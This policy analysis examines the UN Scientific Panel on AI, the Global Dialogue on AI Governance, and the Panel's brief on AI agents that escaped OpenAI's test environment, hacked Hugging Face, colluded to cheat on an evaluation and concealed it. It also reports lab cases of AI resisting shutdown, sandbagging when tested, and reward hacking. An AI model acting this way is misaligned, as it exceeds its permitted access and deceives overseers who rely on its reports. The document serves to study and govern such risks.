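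**Control of autonomous systems.** The members conclude that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Testing is part of the problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose, which hides a dangerous ability. Tests of one agent also miss what happens when several interact. Having a person approve each step does not necessarily improve the outcome. Nobody has turned "human oversight" into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person must step in, whether they can undo an action and who is accountable.

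The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. The report's example of disobedience, in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, comes from laboratories, and the members cite a 2024 survey of AI deception for similar behaviour. They do not estimate how often this happens outside the laboratory or how likely a serious loss of control is. The lack of a proven method still matters to governments, because they cannot assume that a company has solved the problem.

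### What the Co-Chairs said at the launch

The Co-Chairs' summaries mostly followed the report, but both added their own views. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security "and to our species" were too high, and that humanity would fail to realise AI's gains if the world stayed on its present course. The report warns of "catastrophic outcomes", but it does not discuss the survival of the species, and it says only that the gains depend on policy.

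Bengio's main addition was about AI that improves itself. He told reporters that some people in companies expect AI to match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years, after which each version could design a better successor. He stressed that he did not know whether this would happen. The shorter, more cautious version in the report is that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress.

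Ressa also said without qualification that progress was accelerating, whereas the report's summary limits this to "some areas". Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, was wrong to say that the report's findings on inequality were "independently verified". The Panel collected other people's research but did not repeat or audit it.

Reporters pressed the Co-Chairs for advice. UN Transcripts records an Al Jazeera journalist asking why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and Ressa said this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Both were free to give personal opinions, and did so on other questions. Governments that object to a Co-Chair's remarks in an interview may find it hard to separate them from the Panel's work, so the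 Panel would benefit from a rule about when its members speak for it.

### How the IPCC and IPBES do it

Another reporter, from AFP, asked whether the Panel would repeat what she saw as the IPCC's early mistake of describing a danger without telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to separate science from policy. The Panel's procedure differs at every stage from those of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES.

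| | IPCC | IPBES | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments in plenary | Governments in plenary, after requests from treaty bodies and others | The members, within the mandate |
| Outside review | Experts, then experts and governments | Experts, then experts and governments | None formal in 2026 |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Governments, line by line | The members |
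| Time | About six or seven years for a full set of reports | About three years for the global assessment of 2019 | Four months for the preliminary report, then yearly |

The IPCC's 2021 volume on climate science had 234 authors, who handled more than 78,000 review comments. They then condensed the volume into a summary for policymakers, which government delegates went through line by line until nobody objected. Authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, so governments cannot simply invent a finding.

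Government delegates can remove findings from the summaries of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2014, delegates reviewing the summary on reducing emissions cut figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions had grown. The figures remained only in the longer documents, which fewer people read. The UN Panel needed nobody's permission to print that the United States and China have 75% and 15% of the computing power in the largest clusters. Under the IPCC's rules, American and Chinese delegates could have objected to that sentence.

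Governments can also withhold support from a report after approving its summary. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the annual climate talks, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have welcomed the report. But they were arguing about how warmly to receive it, and their earlier approval made it harder to claim that the science was wrong.

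Because the Panel writes its report quickly and without a government veto, the report gets neither thorough review nor government backing. A single round of written comments from outside experts, with published replies, would provide that review in perhaps six weeks without giving governments a veto. The Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, also proposed four working groups of 15 to 20 technical experts, which would have brought in more people to check the work.

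IPCC reports influenced treaties because negotiators were waiting for them. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention in 1992. The second assessment, in 1995, found a discernible human influence on the climate while states were negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. At Paris in 2015, states themselves asked the IPCC for the report on 1.5°C of warming.

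The IPCC also writes the methods that countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. This work is closer to a review function than its assessments are, because it lets others compare countries' figures. The IPCC does not judge whether countries have kept their promises, and expert teams working under the climate treaties examine the national reports.

No AI treaty negotiation depends on the Panel's findings. But the members have said that they will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and are ready to take on new tasks from states, so governments could make a request like the one they made at Paris. A good first request would be a common method for measuring the energy and water that AI uses, since the preliminary report finds that no standard exists. Such a method would probably fit the mandate because it would not tell governments what to do.

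### The International AI Safety Report

When Bengio joined the Panel, he already chaired the International AI Safety Report, which covers the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The British government had asked him to lead it after the Bletchley summit of 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate experts who advise on the drafts, while Bengio and the writers control the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Like the Panel, the writers assess evidence and do not recommend policies.

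The two reports overlap most on how well developers can test, secure and control advanced models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 safety report seven times. One citation supports its point that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Another is for the "evidence dilemma", its central idea that governments may have to act before the evidence is in because waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

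Agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, because they share a chair and some of their researchers. On these subjects, the Panel currently does more to broaden participation and access than to add evidence. Its members come from 37 countries, every UN member state can question its Co-Chairs, and the executive summary appears in all six UN languages.

The rest of the Panel's work overlaps much less with the safety report, which does not set out to assess crop forecasting, maths tutors or the quality of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "intravenous insecticides". Many developing countries care more about these uses of AI than about the newest models.

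The UN overstates the difference when its FAQ says that the Panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses". The members fault other assessments for lacking continuity, but Bengio's safety report has appeared every year since 2024, and the Panel has no appointed members beyond February 2029. A sensible division would leave the detailed work on advanced models to the safety report, with the Panel summarising it briefly and spending its volunteers' time on other subjects. Some overlap may still be worth keeping, because if governments underfunded one body or softened its work, the other could continue. It would also be useful to know if the two reached different conclusions.

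### Questions from the General Assembly

The Co-Chairs may hold exchanges with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the first was the briefing of 19 June 2026. Baerbock, the Assembly's president, gave groups of states five minutes each and single countries three, after which the microphone cut off automatically. She invited delegations to send further questions in writing.

Latvia asked about underserved languages, Poland asked which risks other international talks were underestimating, and the EU asked how the Panel would respond to developments between annual reports. Bengio told Poland that the collective blind spot was the range of possible futures, since AI might stall or keep advancing at its present speed and countries needed to prepare for both. The EU also asked about the Panel's independence, and Ressa listed safeguards, including confidentiality arrangements and strict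 limits on who may attend meetings or see documents.

Some questions did not get a direct answer in that first round of replies. Uruguay had asked how to finance AI in developing countries and how to get around intellectual property barriers, and the EU had asked how the Panel gathers evidence where data are scarce. The Co-Chairs chose which questions to take up, and no rule requires them to publish written answers.

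The timing was worse, because the meeting took place twelve days before the report came out. Governments could only ask what it would contain, and the Co-Chairs repeatedly told them to wait and read it. An exchange a few months after publication would let a delegate ask why the members trusted one study over another, or what they had left out. The Panel could use its second yearly slot for this without any change to the resolution.

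### Information and commitments

The preliminary report shows why the Panel fails the test of access to information. Developers know the most about their systems and design many of the safety tests. Government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share, and the Panel's 40 scientists have even less access. Much of what they write about Mythos comes from Anthropic's publications and from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and used the model.

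At the launch, Ressa suggested giving independent evaluators and national statisticians access to developers' data in ways that protect users' privacy. A government could require companies on its territory to provide this access, but the Panel would need their consent.

The report comes a little closer to measuring conduct against commitments. The members note that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed the companies' own risk limits, and that nobody outside the companies checks those limits. They do not check whether any company followed its published policy. They are also reluctant to name anyone. The report describes the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, but does not name the company. It also describes an election dispute over a social media platform, but does not name the platform.

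In one passage, the members recall that governments committed in the Global Digital Compact to promoting AI literacy, and find that AI literacy teaching is still sparse in schools and training programmes. They do not say which governments have fallen behind. A table showing the share of teachers in each country who have had training would turn the passage into something like a review. It would need comparable national figures but no secret information.

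## The Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI avoided naming companies when it described harm in its preliminary report. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, has two companies in its title. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a single event and is the closest thing so far to an international review of an AI incident.

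Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own) left the restricted environment where OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing their cybersecurity skills. They broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. No person directed the individual steps, and the agents tried to hide that they had cheated on a test.

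### From the breach to the brief

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure |
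|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 0 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raises an alert | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence against its own agents | 4 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly claims responsibility | 5 |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and so does METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | 41 |
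| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | 67 |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the brief came out 70 days after it ended. The agents had already misbehaved in May, at least seven weeks before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI has since conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The Panel published its brief 26 days after the two August reports, which is quick for 40 volunteers. OpenAI largely controlled how long the Panel had to wait for those reports. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. The next day the company promised to publish what it had learned after a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee.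 The Panel could not have hurried that review, even if it had taken six months.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, responded faster than the Panel. Its online monitor of AI incidents includes *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission. The entry is a short AI-generated summary with a label for the type of event and a notice that it should not be taken as the OECD's official view. The monitor is useful for counting incidents but does not explain them.

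### What the members concluded

Most of the brief is about misalignment, meaning that a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its users want. The members contrast this with ordinary error. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as its developers make it more competent, but a misaligned system may get worse, because better planning helps it pursue the wrong goal. In passages that the American news site Common Dreams quotes, the members call the incident a documented example of misalignment, because the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence, a goal no developer had given them.

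The members trace such goals to training. Developers reward an agent for high scores, and it may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). An agent that cheats successfully during training earns the same reward as one that does the work, so neither behavior requires malice.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presents poor security as the default interpretation of the incident. The Panel says that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It worries more that agents may pick up their own goals from the way companies now train them, and then knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. If that is right, a more secure test environment alone cannot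 solve the problem, because a more capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

The members also argue that a failure in one company can cross national borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This supports the kind of incident sharing that the Advisory Body proposed and that states left out of resolution 79/325, but the members do not recommend it. They describe how aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and offer these practices as options. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, added that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

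### Evidence and extrapolation

The members use "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. They distinguish what the incident shows from what might happen later, when the same mechanisms operate in more capable agents. They give no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They note that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. They also say that neither uncertainty nor OpenAI's success in stopping these agents proves that people will keep control of later ones.

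This is a clear improvement on the preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues complained that, in that report, the members had smoothed over disagreement that their mandate required them to document. The distinction is also sound, because one incident can prove that agents are able to do something outside a laboratory but cannot show how often they will. These agents were practising cybersecurity, so we can infer less from their behaviour about an agent that books flights or sorts invoices.

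The publicity was less careful than the brief. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long named for loss of control had all come together this summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. By the brief's definition, control failed only in part, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them. The press release says that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". UN News led its story with the claim that current firewalls are "unravelling" rather than with the press release's caution about severe loss of control.

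### What the Panel could see

The Panel says on its page about the brief that it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation, and wider research. It does not mention any access of its own to OpenAI's records or staff. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the most striking figures in the brief are the around 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR had published those figures on 26 August.

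The members' contribution was therefore to explain the incident to governments and connect it with other research. This is useful because few foreign ministries employ anyone who can follow a technical report on agent behaviour. But OpenAI decided what to include in its account, and the Panel had no independent way to find out what it had left out.

The surviving evidence is also hard to interpret. Much of what outsiders know about the agents' reasons comes from text the agents wrote, either as reasoning before they acted or as messages to each other. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that such text reflects what is plausible given the training data and context, and should not be read as a record of a mind's thoughts. The Panel's members warn that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour,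 but elsewhere they describe agents that "willingly" gave up their own reward as a "sacrifice" for the group. The claim that the agents *knowingly* broke safety instructions depends at least partly on how one reads what they wrote, but their actions, such as entering another company's systems, do not.

### How companies, governments and critics responded

Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the brief on the day it appeared, along with a declaration by 22 countries on controlling the most advanced AI models. He encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Companies were free to decline, and Guterres did not ask OpenAI to respond to the brief's findings.

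OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the brief. The closest it came was two days later, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Bengio both addressed a Security Council meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman called for accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share information about new threats. Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Supporting incident reporting in general is easier for a company than answering a finding about its own incident, but their agreement could still matter if governments ever negotiate such a system.

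Bengio's speech also went further than the brief. The Panel had listed incident reporting as one of several options on Monday, but on Wednesday Bengio, its Co-Chair, asked the Security Council for it. A government could reasonably have wondered whether he was speaking for the Panel's 40 scientists or only for himself.

No government appears to have published a detailed response either, though many were worried about the subject. Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that month, compared with about 50 in 2025. He cited the hacking incidents as the reason for a special UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November. There Guterres called for countries to share lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief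 urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The incidents probably did more than the brief to cause this concern.

At the launch, Panel members spent part of the time trying to calm fears. An AFP reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that people who build AI think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the Panel, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said the truth was more nuanced than either killer robots or no problem at all, although in July she had spoken of risks to "our species". Bengio wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

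Tucker and his co-authors raised a different objection, arguing that the agents did what their developers had built them to do. They said someone had given the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They accused the Panel's members of treating a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about AI, and of paying too little attention to who built the system and what incentives that company had to secure it.

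The criticism is partly unfair. The members write that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment, and they list failures in monitoring and response as well as in the agents. But the press release mentions overlooked cybersecurity practices without identifying who overlooked them, and a review of conduct would have to establish that first.

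The two sides also differ over liability. The members call civil liability an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, but say it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. The critics reply that liability for misconduct already justifies action, without any argument about catastrophe. The critics seem to have the better case for a breach like this one, where the company on each side is known, but the members' doubts are stronger for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible.

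### Whether the brief was a review

The brief has several features of a review. The members worked fast, and neither the UN nor any government could change their findings. They also named the companies and criticized how the incident had happened. A review can be useful without assigning blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent future accidents, and airlines have learned a great deal from them.

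Air accident investigators, however, have a right to examine the wreckage and flight recorders, while the Panel had to rely on what others chose to publish. An American state is better placed than the Panel because it can usually compel a company to hand over documents. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the monitor, records that Alabama opened an official investigation. The same entry links models from Meta and Anthropic to similar escapes. A regular reviewer would want to compare the companies and would need the same information from each.

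The Panel also had no commitment to measure OpenAI against. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, but it probably does not cover this one. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, points out that the Act exempts testing that takes place before a product reaches the market. OpenAI has a safety framework, but the company wrote it and can change it. Basic cybersecurity practice is a sensible standard that most engineers would accept, but OpenAI has not promised the UN that it will meet it.

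Nobody had to reply, either. A government that thought OpenAI's account left out the weeks before the alert could ask the Panel about it, but the Panel could only point to the published reports. The brief is therefore better described as expert commentary on other people's investigations than as a review.

The members could move closer to a review without new powers. Before publishing, they could send OpenAI a list of questions and print its answers, or note that it did not answer. Resolution 79/325 already allows them to consult outside experts, and Guterres has invited the companies to take part. OpenAI might refuse, but governments would then know which questions it declined to answer.

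They would also need to deal with their own interests. The Panel includes employees of Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, and of Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. The press release does not indicate whether any of them stood aside. Four days after the brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The UN has not published how much each donor gave the Panel, so readers cannot easily judge how serious those ties are.

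### Thematic briefs as a tool

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced that it would update its assessment during the year and issue thematic briefs on developments as they arise. The resolution sets no deadline or length for the briefs, and the members could start on the one on this incident without asking any government.

Briefs receive even less scrutiny than the preliminary report did. The members released this one as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones available. That is a reasonable way to publish quickly, but there are small signs of haste. The Panel's page gives the brief two slightly different titles, and the press release repeats one of Lu's sentences. The Panel did not say in the press release whether all 40 members had approved the text, as they had the preliminary report. Governments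 can formally take up the brief at the Dialogue in May 2027, more than seven months after it appeared, when its details will be old.

The Panel's next brief was on a general subject, AI capacity-building. The UN Innovation Network's entry for it, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, listed on 20 November 2026, describes its findings. The members return to two themes of the preliminary report, tools built for one task and poor performance outside English. They also find that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages. They suggest that countries test systems with questions that native speakers have helped to write.

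This is closer to what many developing countries had asked of the Panel, and it involves no company's conduct. With one brief of each kind, it is too early to tell whether the Panel will examine incidents regularly. Tucker and his co-authors asked why the members had chosen this incident over all the others, and a published rule would answer that question. The Panel could, for example, commit to writing a brief whenever an AI system enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. Companies and governments would then know in advance which events would lead to a brief, and the Panel would find it harder to ignore an incident at a company that employs one of its members.

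## What governments do at the Global Dialogue

Governments formally receive the Panel's annual report at the Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 sets the Dialogue's length and timing but leaves most of the programme to the two Co-Chairs. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) notes that the resolution scheduled the first Dialogue alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva. The second will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

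Holding the Dialogue in the same week as other events helps small delegations, which can attend several meetings in one trip. The Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society all took place in Geneva between 6 and 11 July 2026, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. A fixed date is less useful when something goes wrong between meetings. The agents' attack on Hugging Face began four days after the first Dialogue closed, and the UN responded with a special summit in Barbados in November.

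### Six months of consultations

The president of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). The Co-Chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights in the technology industry, saw the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to move away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. This interpretation fits El Salvador better than Estonia, which belongs to the EU and NATO.

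From January 2026 the two ambassadors consulted governments and other groups in person, online and in writing, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half of these came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative, and civil society groups sent the largest share. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a copy of the UN's press release, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, data and computing power that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first. The UN also claimed a consensus for continuing the process after July, citing more than 500 submissions that asked for it. But that is only about a third of the total, and people who write to a new forum usually want it to continue.

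The resolution lists seven themes, which the organisers grouped into four clusters. The United Nations published the match:

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe systems; interoperability of governance approaches |
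| Human rights | Protection of rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

The third cluster combined questions about the models themselves, such as whether one could help someone attack a power grid, with questions about interoperability. Interoperability concerns how one country's rules fit with another's, such as whether regulators in Brazil would accept a safety audit from Japan. Speakers in Geneva concentrated on interoperability.

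### Two days in Geneva

eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by a partnership on digital trade, gives the timetable for the first day, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives the second afternoon. In Geneva time, the programme ran as follows:

| Day | Time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 July | 08:20–09:30 | Opening ceremony |
| | 09:30–10:30 | The Panel presents its report |
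| | 10:30–12:30 | Government statements |
| | 12:30–13:30 | Plenary with other stakeholders |
| | 15:00–17:00 | Clusters on opportunities and on AI divides, at the same time |
| Tuesday 7 July | Morning | Clusters on safe AI and on human rights |
| | 15:00–16:30 | Government statements |
| | 16:30–18:00 | Plenary on lessons from the sessions |
| | 18:00–18:30 | Closing ceremony |

Governments had three and a half hours for plenary statements, but 163 delegations speaking for three minutes each would have needed more than eight hours. On Tuesday the chair resumed Monday's list, starting with Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Delegations with small staffs had to choose between the two clusters on Monday afternoon, one of which dealt with the capacity gaps that matter most to poorer countries.

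Reported attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. On the first day, Tammsaar told reporters there were more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The lower figure appeared two months later and is probably more reliable, since early counts often include people who register but don't attend.

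At the opening ceremony, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems (the most advanced models) and common methods of checking their risks. He also called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. It would oblige companies to test a system for child safety before letting children use it, stop it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a human. If companies sign such a pledge, governments could ask them precise questions about it at a later Dialogue.

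Guterres conceded that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI but still called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Delegations keep to the resolution's civilian scope more closely than he did.

### A morning on safe AI

The cluster on safe AI lasted almost three hours. It opened with speeches, and then panels alternated with statements from the floor, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, also an automatic transcript. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the cluster.

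By the 2027 Dialogue, Bogantes Zamora wanted to see shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and ways to evaluate models in many languages. Finlay suggested that governments and others define a baseline of good practice and use each yearly Dialogue to measure the field's progress. Her proposal came closest to a review function, but she did not say who would do the measuring or whether it would cover individual states.

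Virginia Dignum, one of the Umeå researchers who had criticised the Panel's preliminary report, moderated the first panel discussion. She had 25 minutes for five speakers and held each to three minutes. Bilge Demirköz, a member of the Panel, ran out of time as she reached the second half of the question she had been given, about who bears the costs of conflicting rules, and had to answer it in her one-minute closing remarks. Dignum apologised to the speakers for cutting them off and said those were her orders.

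Dignum asked which existing rules could serve as a common foundation. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, named the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary code for AI developers. Japan and its partners in Southeast Asia had compared their frameworks and found far more common ground than gaps. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, reported less success with a similar effort. Infosys had built an AI model to match rules automatically, which he said was not easy because the differences appear only in the detailed requirements. He gave the example of "transparency", which in an international technical standard means that a company can explain its model, but in the EU's AI Act means keeping evidence such as system logs.

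Ahmed's example is a good reason not to assume that two frameworks agree because they use the same words. But Iida did not say how Japan had dealt with such cases. Dignum moved on to her next question, and Iida used his one minute of closing remarks to praise interoperability and cooperation in general.

Governments and other participants took turns making statements from the floor, following a list that had closed beforehand. The microphone switched off when a speaker's time ran out, and it cut off the Universal Postal Union's speaker while they were describing what the agency had done. The chairs called fifteen speakers in the first round, but only nine spoke. Latvia, Brazil, France and South Africa were the only governments among them. Austria, Botswana, Togo and Oman were on the list but did not speak.

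Several speakers raised the lack of a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. The science adviser at the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that without a shared reporting system, regulators in one country may never learn from a failure in another. Latvia's delegate reported that people collecting text to train a European language model had to remove millions of articles planted by a coordinated disinformation network, and had no way to warn others. A speaker for an Indian research centre asked for structured incident reporting. States had left such a channel out of resolution 79/325.

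Latvia did not say who ran the network. In a consultative body, it could have asked a government it suspected and expected an answer. In Geneva, the chair thanked Latvia and then called on the accounting firm EY.

No government questioned another during that panel or the round of statements, and the facilitators' instructions for the floor did not mention replies. Moderators asked the questions. In the second panel, for example, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, asked the British minister Seema Malhotra which shared testing methods matter most. Malhotra described the work of Britain's safety institute and of the Network, which Britain chairs. Her answer was useful, but no government had raised a concern about Britain for her to address.

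Even so, the speakers disagreed on whether states should have common rules at all. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, wanted the same basic rules for AI everywhere, as in civil aviation. The Emirati adviser warned that a single standard could end up as the lowest common denominator. Brazil defended each state's right to its own regulation, while a Mexican academic asked for a binding legal minimum in all countries. Nobody had to defend their position against the others.

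Before the second panel, the facilitators told everyone in the room to find a stranger and spend four minutes discussing the one priority they wanted the chairs to report. The transcript does not include these conversations, which were probably the freest exchange of the morning.

### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September, nine weeks after the meeting. It has 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University. In the text that the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, the Co-Chairs observe four areas of "emerging convergence":

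- AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Unequal infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children from harm.
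- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a platform for making different approaches and initiatives fit together.

Almost any government could accept all four areas without changing what it does. The second comes closest to a demand, but the Co-Chairs do not say who should invest or how much. The areas roughly match the four clusters, but they leave out the half of the third cluster about developing safe systems and keep only the half about interoperability, which appears in the last area. None of the four mentions frontier models or AI incidents, although Guterres raised frontier models in his opening speech and several speakers raised incidents.

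The Center on International Cooperation uses the summary to identify remaining gaps as well as areas of agreement. Some gaps were obvious in the safe-AI cluster, where speakers disagreed on how much countries' rules should have in common. The summary's phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches" suits both Brazil and Cervera Navas because it leaves that question open.

Protecting children is the most specific subject on the list, and it already has support outside the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes G7 commitments that summer on safety by design and on AI-generated images of child abuse. Baerbock told reporters that governments and companies should protect children without waiting for the next Dialogue or for all 193 states to agree. Her advice was sensible, but it implies that a universal forum may be the slowest place to act.

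### A talking shop?

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) warned the UN in January against two days of scripted national statements. It proposed six outcomes, including a framework for evaluating frontier models. The Dialogue went a little better than the paper feared, because moderators asked questions and companies and researchers spoke between governments. But most delegations that spoke in plenary did so from a list, and the evaluation framework was not among the areas of convergence.

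Supporters usually defend the Dialogue on the grounds that it gives governments equal standing. Developing countries take part "not as observers", according to the UN release in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This matters to the 118 countries that the Advisory Body found in none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. Even a scripted statement puts a government's position on the public record, and for some of those countries it may be their first statement on AI, though this does not mean other governments will listen.

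Critics from civil society complained more about their lack of influence than about being left out. At a Global Network Initiative event in Geneva, participants in four discussion groups agreed that such forums have provided platforms for exchange but have not shown how contributions from outside government shape the outcome. They also said that too much inclusion was symbolic. Organisations other than governments did have a strong presence in the safe-AI cluster, supplying five of the nine speakers in the first round. The United Nations planned for the cluster discussions to suggest priority actions for the Co-Chairs to consider. WITNESS, a group that uses video to defend human rights, asked for a working group on the authenticity of online content before the next Dialogue. The Co-Chairs could answer the complaint with little effort by publishing a table of such proposals and what they did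 with each.

Some people had trouble attending. The speaker for the Indian research centre was standing in for a colleague, Geetha Raju, who could not get a visa at short notice. Switzerland issues the visas, but the UN can send invitations earlier. It was still taking offers to lead the clusters until 28 May, less than six weeks before the meeting.

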